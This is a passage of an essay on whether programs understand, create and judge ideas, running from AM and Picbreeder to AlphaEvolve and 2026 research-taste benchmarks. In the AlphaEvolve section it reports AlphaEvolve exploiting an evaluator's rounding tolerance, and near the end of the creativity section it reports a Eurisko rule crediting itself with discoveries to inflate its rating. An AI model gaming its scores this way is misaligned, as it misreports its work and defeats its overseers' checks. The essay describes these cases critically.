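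The school method is a good explanation of why the sum is 95, even though the model found the answer another way, so the mismatch doesn't show that the model couldn't explain addition. But it does mean that researchers can't rely on a model's account to find out what it did, and that a model may learn a skill and a fluent explanation of it from different parts of its training.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found internal states that are more closely tied to what a model says about itself. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger and more recent model. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they measured which changes to the activations would make the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand sample texts so that the result would reflect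 a general readiness to use the word rather than the context of one sentence.

When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it, the activations just before its answer contained a component for "soccer". They replaced this component with the one for "rugby", and the model said it had thought of rugby. They then repeated the experiment with many concepts, splitting the model's representation of each into two parts. One part, which their method linked to words, typically accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variance. Swapping this part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped all the rest.

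The method picks out activations by their effect on words, so it isn't very surprising that changing them changes the model's words. In a more informative experiment, the model worked out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The method picked up the intermediate step, "nine", and then, in later layers, the answer, "seven", although neither word appeared in the output.

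The model also used information that it wasn't ready to put into words. When it continued a story set in the past, it chose the right tense, but "past" was not among the words its activations pointed to. The word did appear there when the researchers asked when the events took place. If the same is true of arithmetic, Claude 3.5 Haiku may have been able to use its two calculations but not report them.

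The researchers call these reportable states a workspace, after a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic revised its report partly in response to questions from two neuroscientists. The report takes no position on whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings don't settle the question. The findings therefore give people no reason to change their minds if they think, as Bourget does, that grasping an idea is a conscious experience.

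### Grading understanding by mechanism

Beckmann and Queloz propose that we grade a model's understanding by the mechanism it uses. They distinguish three grades:

- **Conceptual understanding** requires one internal representation that links the many ways in which a thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, had a pattern of activation that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.
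- **State-of-the-world understanding** requires connecting such representations into facts and, at best, updating them, as the Othello model updates its board.
- **Principled understanding** requires a circuit that gives the right answer for a whole class of cases, as the clock method does.

They apply these grades to particular tasks, because a single model contains memorised phrases, rules of thumb and general methods, and often uses several at once. This fits the uneven results of the other studies. A model could have a good mechanism for defining a haiku but only a rough one for writing one.

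Beckmann and Queloz also ask whether models can find a new principle after training. In 2025 they noted that language models had trouble with ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. That evidence is out of date, because later models have done much better on the first version of the test. But nobody can tell from their scores alone what kind of mechanism solved the puzzles.

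Searle would reject all three grades, since a circuit in a trained network is still part of a program. Even for people who don't share his view, the top grade looks too easy to reach. A wall clock also adds hours by rotation and is right every time, yet nobody thinks it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network's method emerged from examples, whereas a clockmaker designed the clock's. But training produced the method, and the finished network only carries it out. If engineers typed the same weights into another computer, the copy would do everything the original does without having been trained.

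A better reason to withhold the top grade is that neither the clock nor the network can use the principle for anything else. A pupil who sees why hours wrap around can work out that 100 days after a Monday is a Wednesday, because 100 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The network accepts only the numbers from 0 to 112 and always adds them modulo 113, so researchers can't test it on weekdays. Vafa's team could test their network on a new task, and it failed. To show that a system understands a principle, researchers would need to find a mechanism that implements it and show that the system also uses that mechanism to solve a different problem where the principle applies.

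## When a search program finds something new, who recognises its value?

The network that learned modular addition solved a problem that people had set. Other programs search for results that nobody has specified, such as a new mathematical concept or an unfamiliar kind of picture. Most of what they produce is worthless, so somebody or something has to choose which results to keep. If the program's own rules do this, the person who wrote the rules may have done the judging in advance.

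### Rules for what is interesting

In the mid-1970s, Douglas Lenat wrote a program called AM to explore elementary mathematics. It defined concepts, collected examples of them and proposed conjectures, but it couldn't prove theorems and had no target. Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, explains that it started with 115 concepts, such as set equality, and more than 200 rules of thumb. The rules proposed tasks and supplied reasons for doing them. AM rated each task by these reasons and always worked on the one with the highest rating.

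For example, AM looked for pairs of equal sets and found very few. One of its rules was to generalise any concept with few examples, because "a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting". AM therefore loosened its test for equality in several ways, and one of the looser tests was true of any two sets of the same size. This led to the natural numbers, and later to multiplication and divisors. Another rule was to look at the extreme cases of a function. For the number of divisors, the extremes are primes, which have very few, and numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six.

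Lenat had not come across these highly divisible numbers before. He developed a small theory of them, then learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined them in 1915. *Evaluating AM* (1978), Lenat's own assessment of the program, sets a strict test for a discovery, which is that neither he nor the program's user already knew the idea. Otherwise, his rules or the user's guidance might have contained a hidden path to it. Two of AM's ideas passed: the highly divisible numbers, and the idea that any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles whose sizes are prime numbers of degrees.

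AM defined about 200 concepts. Lenat thought about 130 were reasonable to explore and about two dozen were significant. The rest were useless. One useless operation checked whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, "true" or "false", into an unrelated set. AM's ratings matched his opinion well, since all but two of the useless concepts were rated far below the good ones.

AM did sort its results, but by rules that Lenat had drawn from mathematicians' experience and called "compiled hindsight". He also admitted that the best examples of AM's work were brought "to full fruition only by a human developer".

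Even so, a person's rules don't always give the same result as his own judgment. In a passage he had marked for omission from the draft of *Evaluating AM*, Lenat recalls disliking the time AM spent on numbers with many divisors. He was sure that primes were far more valuable. His rules kept directing AM back to the topic anyway, partly because these numbers had a simple definition and were the opposite of primes, which had already proved interesting. The rules gave a better estimate of the topic's value than Lenat did at first, though only he saw that it deserved a theory.

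It is hard to tell whether AM's general rules led it to the numbers or whether Lenat's choices had made that result likely from the start. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, found the program's techniques "somewhat obscure". They used it to illustrate a wider problem in artificial intelligence, that researchers built impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the ideas behind them. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded or failed.

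Lenat later gave part of the credit to the programming language. His 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes AM as a program that changed short pieces of code in Lisp, a language with deep ties to mathematics. For example, a Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their items in order until both lists run out. If you delete the comparison of items, the program tests only whether the lists run out together, so a small change to the code has produced the useful concept of two lists having the same length.

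When Lenat applied the same kinds of change to his rules of thumb, he nearly always got useless rules. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown ask "where the meaning really resides" in AM's discoveries. If their explanation is right, Lisp supplied AM with an unusually high proportion of good candidates, which made AM look more discerning than it was. Haase (1987) notes in *Discovery Systems* that AM did not lead to a generation of automated super-mathematicians, and Lenat and Brown's explanation would also help explain why.

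### Pictures that nobody set out to find

On the website Picbreeder, users themselves picked the images they liked from a batch, and the software varied those to make the next batch. Users could publish their results for others to develop further. A small network drew each image by taking the position of each point and returning its shade of grey. The networks began with five connections and gained more through random changes.

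A chain of Picbreeder users arrived at a striking picture of a skull after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who picked those weren't trying to make a skull. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) made six Picbreeder images into targets and tested whether the same algorithm could find such pictures again if a score replaced the users.

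The score compared a candidate with the target at every pixel, looking at both the shade and how it changed from one pixel to the next. Each comparison gave a penalty of

1 − e^(−5|*c* − *t*|)

where *c* is the candidate's value and *t* the target's. On a scale from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.39, and a difference of 0.5 gives 0.92. The software averaged the penalties, squared the average and subtracted it from 1. A run succeeded if an image scored more than 0.75. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 images per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

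| Image | Successful runs | Average generations with a target | Generations on Picbreeder | Average connections with a target | Connections on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

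The algorithm could produce all six images, because it had already done so. The scoring formula also worked when the task was easy enough. When the researchers supplied the right network structure for the simplest image, leaving the search to adjust only the strengths of five connections, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

Woolley and Stanley blame the use of a target. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a search that rewards resemblance discards them, and a more accurate measure of resemblance would make this worse. The program that searched for a line from Hamlet didn't have this problem, because every extra correct letter brought it closer to the answer.

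The experiment doesn't show that people are better than a program at reaching a target. Woolley and Stanley say that users who arrive wanting a particular picture often get frustrated, and that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve the skull again from scratch. The original users had an easier task because any appealing picture would do, and the researchers then chose targets from the pictures that had turned out well.

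Unlike the score, the users' standards could change in response to what appeared on the screen. A person who kept a picture because she liked its symmetry might later notice that it resembled a face, and start choosing pictures for that resemblance instead. The software had no information about faces or skulls, so only the users recognised them.

### Rewarding whatever is new

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley devised a search that needs neither a target nor a person to choose at every step. Novelty search rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. Its score is

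*ρ*(*x*) = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ)/*k*

where *d*₁ to *d*ₖ are the distances between the behaviour *x* and the *k* most similar behaviours on record. Suppose the candidates are robots in a maze, their behaviour is the place where they stop, and *k* is 3. A robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 metres from the nearest earlier stopping places scores 2. One that reaches an unexplored corridor, 8, 9 and 10 metres from the nearest, scores 9.

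A search that rewards robots for getting close to a maze's exit can get stuck in a dead end across a wall from the exit. Novelty search soon stops rewarding robots for going there because many already have. Woolley and Stanley report that novelty search solved deceptive mazes more often and more quickly than a search with an objective, and found simpler networks.

People still set this criterion. They decide what counts as behaviour, how to measure distance and how many neighbours to compare. If they recorded how often a robot's wheels turned instead of where it stopped, a robot could score well by spinning on the spot for an unusually long time. But the criterion doesn't describe the result people want, and a behaviour that scores highly at first may score badly later. It also doesn't measure value. A robot that finds a new dead end can score as well as one that finds the exit, so people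 also have to write a separate test for success.

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) discuss a definition of open-endedness that requires more than novelty. A team led by Tim Rocktäschel of Google DeepMind calls a system open-ended if its products keep surprising an observer but become more predictable as the observer sees more of their history. Television static is always new, but it isn't open-ended because watching more of it doesn't help anyone predict what comes next.

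This is an improvement, but what is surprising or learnable depends on the observer. Harvey makes the same point about beauty and creativity in *In Praise of Evolution and Opacity*. He thinks researchers must state whose judgement they mean, and that "human" is too vague because tastes differ across cultures and centuries. Novelty search therefore removes the target, but people must still decide which differences matter and to whom.

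### A strange move at Go

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where an expert would hardly ever play. Commentators at first wondered whether the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, a former European champion, came to think it was beautiful. AlphaGo won the game.

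AlphaGo had one network that estimated how likely a strong human player was to make each move, and another that estimated the chance of winning from each position. DeepMind had trained the second on the results of games that the program played against itself. To choose a move, AlphaGo explored many possible continuations. In simplified form, it preferred to explore the move with the highest value of

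*Q* + *cP*/(1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is the average estimated result of that move so far, *P* is the estimated probability that a person would play it, *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it, and *c* sets the weight of the second term. The search tries a popular move early, but the move's bonus shrinks each time the search returns to it. An unpopular move can then score higher if it leads to better positions.

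DeepMind reported that *P* for move 37 was about 1 in 10,000. This low value reflected how unusual the move was, and it counted against the move. AlphaGo chose the move because its expected results were good, while people called it creative because it was both good and unusual.

A good move in Go is one that helps to win, and AlphaGo estimated that better than the commentators did. People wrote the rules that decide who wins, but AlphaGo learned its value estimate through training and used it on positions that no one had ever seen. It therefore had a standard for good moves, but none for what makes a move an interesting idea. A player who admires move 37 can describe the idea behind it, look for other places to use it and teach it to a pupil. AlphaGo could make similar moves in other games, but its search did not need a record that they were similar.

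### Scores for problems without known answers

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for computer programs. People first write an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate program. Language models then propose changes to good candidates, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones guide the next round of proposals. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Mathematicians had been trying to reduce that number for decades, so people knew before the search began that such a result would be valuable.

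In November 2025, Terence Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and two co-authors reported that they had tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answers to most of them and improved on several. But Tao wrote that it was very good at finding loopholes in evaluators. One problem asked for a shape in which each corner is equally far from four others. The evaluator allowed for tiny rounding errors, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, where the differences in distance were small enough to be counted as rounding errors. The shape scored well but didn't solve the problem, and people had to notice this and write a stricter evaluator.

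People also found value that the score hadn't measured. Another problem concerned Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid. Through every point of the grid there must be a line that lies entirely in the set, except perhaps at that point, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible. The evaluator scored particular sets, but Tao recognised ideas in the output of AlphaEvolve and another DeepMind tool that he could use for a whole family of sets. He developed them into a new construction and proved by hand that it worked.

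### Programs that assess their own work

The philosopher Margaret Boden held that a creative idea must be new, surprising and valuable. She distinguished ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that are new to humanity. AM's useless operations were probably new to humanity, but they fail her test because they have no value. An idea can pass Boden's test even if its producer can't tell that it is valuable. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Budd and Scarfe quote, thinks a creator must also be able to understand and judge what it has made.

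Colton (2008) proposes in *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems* that creative software needs skill, appreciation and imagination. A painter without skill would produce nothing, one without appreciation would produce nothing of value, and one without imagination would only imitate others. The artist Harold Cohen spent decades developing AARON, a program that invented and painted scenes. Each morning he looked through its output and decided which pictures to keep. Colton does not call AARON creative, because it could not assess its own work.

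Colton is more generous to HR, his own program for inventing mathematical concepts. At each step, HR picks its most interesting concept and builds new ones from it. It measures interest by adding up several scores, which the user weights. Colton once gave HR only the ability to multiply, and ten minutes later it had found that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square.

A number is refactorable if the count of its divisors is one of its divisors. For example, 9 has three divisors, and 3 divides 9. HR's conjecture is true because divisors come in pairs, such as 1 and 15 or 3 and 5 for the number 15. Only a square has a divisor that pairs with itself, so only squares have an odd number of divisors. An odd number has no even divisors, so an odd refactorable number must have an odd number of divisors, which makes it a square.

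Colton says that HR appreciates its concepts because it measures how interesting they are and changes its behaviour accordingly. This is too weak a test of appreciation, because the target-phrase program also scored its strings and acted on the scores, but it didn't appreciate Hamlet. Colton's three conditions are more useful for explaining what leads people to regard software as creative, which was his main concern. They don't establish that a program that scores its work can judge it as Cohen judged AARON's.

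*An Artistic Dialogue with the Artificial* (Norton, Heath and Ventura, 2011) describes DARCI, a program that learned its standard for judging images from examples instead of being given a formula. Visitors to a website labelled images with adjectives such as "happy" or "cold", and neural networks learned to predict these labels from light, colour, texture and shape. Given a photograph and an adjective, DARCI tries combinations of image filters, scores the results with the networks, then keeps and recombines the best combinations.

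In March 2010, DARCI was the only judge of an art show called *Fitness Function*. It scored each picture for how well it fitted two secret descriptions, "phantasmagoric" and an invented adjective for work that the university's art museum might accept. Ninety-three people submitted 787 images, and 145 scored the 70 points out of 100 needed to be displayed. Visitors found the choices opinionated and rather odd. One man submitted 106 images, experimenting with lighting and other changes, and had 38 (36 per cent) accepted, compared with 16 per cent for everyone else. He may have made better pictures, or he may have worked out what DARCI scored highly. The show had no human jury whose choices could help to settle this.

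### A human standard inside the program

A critic can object that DARCI still relies on a human criterion, which has only been moved inside the program. People supplied the labels, just as Lenat supplied AM's rules and Colton's users supplied the weights for HR. Harvey argues that evolving a machine always requires a fitness function, and that this requires a person or some other living judge. If people are too slow to judge millions of designs, he suggests evolving automated critics and comparing their taste with human judgement once a day. He estimates that evolution can take in at most about one bit of information per generation. A year of daily comparisons would then give the critics at most about 365 bits, equivalent to 365 yes-or-no answers about what people like.

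The objection is right about where the standard comes from, but DARCI's networks could apply it to hundreds of pictures no labeller had seen, as a dog-show judge applies a kennel club's standard to new dogs. A stronger objection is that DARCI learned so little. Norton and colleagues taught art students invented adjectives using the example images they had given DARCI. The students quickly picked out relevant features from a few examples, such as a single subject in a dark scene for a word that secretly meant "lonely". DARCI needed hundreds of examples and could use only the features its designers had specified.

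In another exercise, the researchers put students in the position of an optimiser. They asked them to draw pictures and told them only a score, not what it measured. One group was earning points for scary pictures. After somebody's pirate ship scored well, the others drew pirates too, and eventually everyone was drawing skulls. Like the chess pupil whose coach rewarded only wins, these students already had judgement of their own, so the exercise doesn't show whether a score can give a machine judgement.

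A program could go further by revising its standard. DARCI's networks change when people correct its labels, but Colton thinks that an automated painter should eventually develop its own taste. He took a step towards this by using HR to invent fitness functions for a painting program, which then composed scenes to satisfy a standard he had not explicitly specified. This weakens the complaint that people wrote the criterion, but a new criterion may be worse than the old one, so a program needs some way to tell which changes are improvements if it is to improve its taste.

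Lenat ran into this difficulty with Eurisko, AM's successor, which could create new rules of thumb and rate their worth. One new rule soon earned almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. He eventually protected part of the code so that Eurisko's rules couldn't alter it. The program could still revise its standards, but a person had to decide which part of them stayed fixed.

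## Can current AI systems judge ideas, including their own?

A language model can compare ideas without a built-in rating system like Eurisko's. If you describe two research projects and ask which is more promising, it will pick one and give reasons. We can therefore test the claim that a machine built by optimisation has no way to assess its outputs as ideas.

In 2026, several teams tried to measure AI models' research taste, the ability to judge which questions, methods and results are worth pursuing. Most took their standard of good taste from what researchers had cited, published or preferred.

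### Predicting which papers people will cite

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict which of two papers had more citations. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had clearly more citations than the other. A model read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and chose a paper. It received a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 for choosing the other.

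In the tests, the researchers showed each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted an answer as right only if the model chose the more cited paper both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25 per cent. The table gives the scores of their best judge, a version of the open model Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters.

| What decided the better paper | Pairs | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
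|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Attention online | 599 | 78.1 | 86.3 |

GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6 per cent on the first test, so the trained judge's lead over it could easily be chance. The trained judge's improvement over its own earlier score is less likely to be chance. The improvement also carried over to other subjects. A version trained only on computer science papers went from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent at comparing physics papers.

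The largest improvements in the study are less impressive than they look. The smallest model went from 5.3 to 61.9 per cent, but it started far below chance. A model that always picks the first paper scores zero on this test, so some of the gain may have come from learning to ignore the order of the papers.

The judge's standard came from people, but the judge can apply it to papers that nobody has cited yet. It is less clear that the standard is adequate. The judge correctly predicted, for example, that a paper on a training method would attract more citations than a paper on generating training data. It reasoned that data-generation techniques change quickly, while good training methods stay useful for longer. This is a sensible forecast of what other researchers will need, but it doesn't assess whether either method works. An earlier test, *TastyBench*, found leading models quite bad at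 predicting how fast papers gain citations, and its team also suspected that citations were a flawed measure of taste.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train a second model to propose ideas. This proposer read a paper and wrote several ideas for following it up, and the judge compared every idea with every other. If there are *G* ideas and one of them wins *w* of its comparisons, its reward is

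*w*/(*G* − 1)

so an idea that beats five of seven rivals earns about 0.71. After training, a panel of three leading language models preferred the proposer's ideas to those of its untrained version for 81.5 per cent of 200 papers.

Most of this improvement didn't depend on citations. When the researchers trained the same proposer with a judge that had never learned from citations, the proposer still beat its untrained version 73 per cent of the time. It may largely have learned to write ideas that language models rate highly. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the ideas' value is unknown.

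### Scoring papers out of 100

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, asked ten models to score 300 papers in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance. The target score for each paper was

0.295*A* + 0.118*B* + 0.116*C* + 0.089*D* + 0.129*E* + 0.101*F* + 0.153*G*

where each letter is a score out of 100:

- *A* measures citations
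- *B* measures the breadth of the paper's references
- *C* measures how far its content differs from earlier work
- *D* measures how far it breaks with the existing literature
- *E* measures how unusual its combination of concepts is
- *F* measures the size of the team and the number of countries it comes from
- *G* measures the prestige of the journal

A 1998 physics paper on cooling trapped atoms scored 79 for breaking with the literature, 14 for its team, and 46 overall. Adding enough foreign co-authors to raise the team score to 100 would have raised the overall score to 55 without changing the idea.

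The researchers weighted each measure according to how well it predicted citations and journal prestige in 998 quantum physics papers. A measure of novelty therefore counts for more if it correlates with conventional success.

Qwen-3.8-max did best, with errors that added up to 24 per cent of the true total. It is made by Alibaba, where most of the team works. To do that well, it needed tools for looking up each paper's citation count, journal and authors, which make up much of the target score. Without the tools, models tended to rate papers too highly.

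With or without tools, the models' scores for *C*, *D* and *E* barely correlated with the targets. These three measures come closest to assessing the idea itself. But formulas calculate their targets from keywords, reference lists and similar data, so we can't tell from the mismatch whether the models' scores or the targets were wrong.

### Anticipating what researchers do next

A good judge of research should also be able to propose research. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from it. They then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers that researchers in those areas released between January and August 2026.

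They first compared what the proposals and papers cited. The overlap between two reference lists is the number of works on both divided by the number on either. If a proposal and a paper each cite 20 works and share 10, the overlap is 10/30, or about 0.33. To compare ideas, a language model checked whether a proposal and a paper agreed on the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Agreement on a point had the weight

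−log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that point. If half of them do, the weight is 1, and if one in 16 does, it is 4, so unlikely agreements count for more.

The researchers also scored the 2026 papers against one another to get a human level. The models reached about 26 per cent of that level on citations and 18 per cent on ideas. The human level is itself low, at about 11 to 14 out of 100 on ideas, because researchers rarely duplicate each other's projects. People had an advantage, since they could read each other's drafts during 2026 while the models had only the older literature. But the models got little closer to the human level when they wrote up to 17 times as many proposals.

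Models matched people more closely in the problems they chose than in their methods for solving them. One human paper retrained a network too large to fit in memory so that it would reuse the parts already loaded. For the same problem, a model proposed leaving the network unchanged and predicting which parts it would need next. Both plans seem reasonable, so choosing a different method from people doesn't necessarily show poor judgment.

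Matching human ideas was a poor guide to quality. Eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without being told which were which. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but its proposals got the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, but its proposals got 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Zhong and colleagues therefore say their benchmark measures agreement with a community's choices, not scientific merit.

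The reviewers gave the models' proposals an average of 50 for their chance of success, compared with 71 for the human papers. The gap was wider for proposals that had no human counterpart, so Zhong and colleagues concluded that these were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. Their conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favours people because researchers tend to write up projects that worked, whereas nobody had tried the proposals. The reviewers also guessed correctly that a proposal came from a machine 86 per cent of the time, and may have marked it down for that.

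### Agreeing with experts

Other studies asked models to choose between options that people had already judged. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), eight models read about a project's goal and results, then chose between two possible next steps. The project's authors had recommended one, and the other came from a similar paper. The test included 80 such choices, based on 19 machine-learning papers, and the models saw each one in both orders.

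The models chose the authors' option both times in 45 to 67.5 per cent of cases, and the other option both times in 15 to 36.2 per cent. In the remaining cases, their choice changed with the order. Ten people who tried some of the questions chose the authors' option 61.1 per cent of the time, but they saw only one order, so we can't compare them directly with the models.

The authors' option was closer in meaning to the project description in 80 per cent of the pairs. A program that always picked the closer option would therefore have agreed with the authors more often than any model did, without judging anything.

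The disagreements are more informative. In one project, a system sent each task to the right AI agent 90 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed out that a job with ten steps would then succeed only about 35 per cent of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. It therefore recommended making long jobs more reliable, while the authors wanted better software for coordinating the agents. When the researchers asked it to predict what the authors would do, it switched to the authors' option. In this case, the model could distinguish its own recommendation from what other people would choose, and its recommendation may have been better.

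But that case was unusual. Trehan and Chopra varied the wording in four ways, one of which asked the model to predict the authors' choice. On average, at least two-thirds of the disagreements remained after each change. So in most of these cases, we can't tell whether a model had a different view of the project or was bad at guessing what its authors wanted.

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers rated AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the raters felt confident and the scores were far apart. Anthropic's Fable 5 picked the proposal the researchers preferred 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher. With so few pairs, the tested models' results are uncertain by about 10 percentage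 points either way, and almost all were hard to distinguish from guessing.

A commenter on the online version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the model had a fair chance to form a considered opinion, because the people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model couldn't search the web. The team kept only the pairs on which researchers were confident, which made its answers more reliable but left out contested proposals, where an independent opinion would be most useful.

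*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge the soundness of research proposals. It uses 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. According to Zhong and colleagues, models rated unsound ideas as sound. A convincing description can evidently lead a model to miss a faulty method, as it sometimes does with people.

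### Assessing their own work

A model that prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues separated these possibilities in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) using questions with known answers in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and that preference was usually correct. But they were also more likely than weaker models to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this bias.

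Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models notice their own mistakes. Tsui inserted the same errors into both a model's own answer and text from somebody else. The fourteen open models tested often corrected an error in the other person's text but failed to correct the same error in their own. On average, they had this blind spot 64.5 per cent of the time. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the rate by 89.3 per cent, though the word doesn't identify what was wrong. Many of the models could therefore recognise the error but didn't check for it. None of them had the step-by-step reasoning training that is now common, so newer models may do better.

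Somebody can look up the mistakes in these experiments, but people may have to try a research idea to find out whether it is any good. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto first found that expert reviewers considered a language model's research ideas more novel than those of human researchers. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they had 43 researchers carry out ideas from both sources, spending over 100 hours on each. Once reviewers could see the results, they lowered their scores more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the model's lead disappeared.

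Tong and colleagues cite the first of these studies as evidence that models struggle to tell promising ideas from only superficially new ones. The second shows that human experts had the same trouble. Their opinions before the experiments poorly predicted how the ideas would turn out, yet most tests of research taste treat such opinions as the right answers.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. This suggests that technical skill shouldn't be treated as evidence of judgement, though the study covered only two cases and the original authors may have favoured their own approach.

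### Judging by results

Researchers can avoid relying on opinions by letting models choose experiments and measuring the results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal* with eight AI research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt. The experts and models only described the experiments to run. The same coding model then ran them and reported the results, so programming skill made no difference.

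Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip. The researchers measured taste by how much of that time a participant needed to reach a given score. If the expert used 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Fable 5.1 had about 1.7 on the seven problems it attempted, but its interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have been no better than the experts. Only Claude Opus 5.5's lead over the experts is reasonably certain, and the size of that lead is very uncertain.

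This is better evidence of judgement than agreement with experts, because a bad experiment doesn't improve the score however much reviewers like it. But people had chosen the problems, which had quick feedback and a clear measure of success, so the models didn't have to decide whether a problem was worth solving. They had to find a good way to raise a score and could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn note that their benchmark covers only the experimental part of research taste.

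### Imitation and independent judgement

If a future model agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other, it may have learned only to predict their approval, as the bookseller predicts sales, or it may have acquired its own standard from their choices, as the dog-show judge did from the kennel club's rules. It could also do both, since learning to recognise what good experts recognise may be the easiest way to predict their approval.

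We can learn more from cases where the model and the experts disagree. Suppose experts pick the better of two projects 70 per cent of the time, and a model copies them but makes occasional random errors. When it disagrees with them, it is right only if they are wrong, so it is right in 30 per cent of the disagreements. Suppose a second model is also right 70 per cent of the time, but its mistakes are independent of theirs. The chance that it is right and they are wrong is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 per cent, and the chance of the reverse is the same, so it is right in half of the disagreements. A model that did this well would have a source of judgement besides the experts' opinions, even though it was no more accurate than they were.

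A model's judgments should be compared with the experts' combined opinion. If five experts are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. A model that learned to predict the majority's opinion could beat any one of the experts without having a standard of its own. This might explain some of Opus 5.5's success, because its training text contains the experience of many researchers.

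To run this test, somebody would have to record the disagreements in advance and then carry out both projects in each pair. The studies that compared models with experts' choices didn't do this. A game of Go settles such disagreements with much less work, and AlphaGo's wins, including the one with move 37, show that it wasn't just copying people.

Some philosophers would say there is nothing for the test to detect, because they think good taste is just agreement with qualified judges. Tong and colleagues appeal to a similar idea when they cite David Hume, who argued in 1757 that the joint verdict of such judges sets the standard of taste. But Hume also borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste a cask of wine. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other says the same but for a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until the cask is empty and they find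 an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

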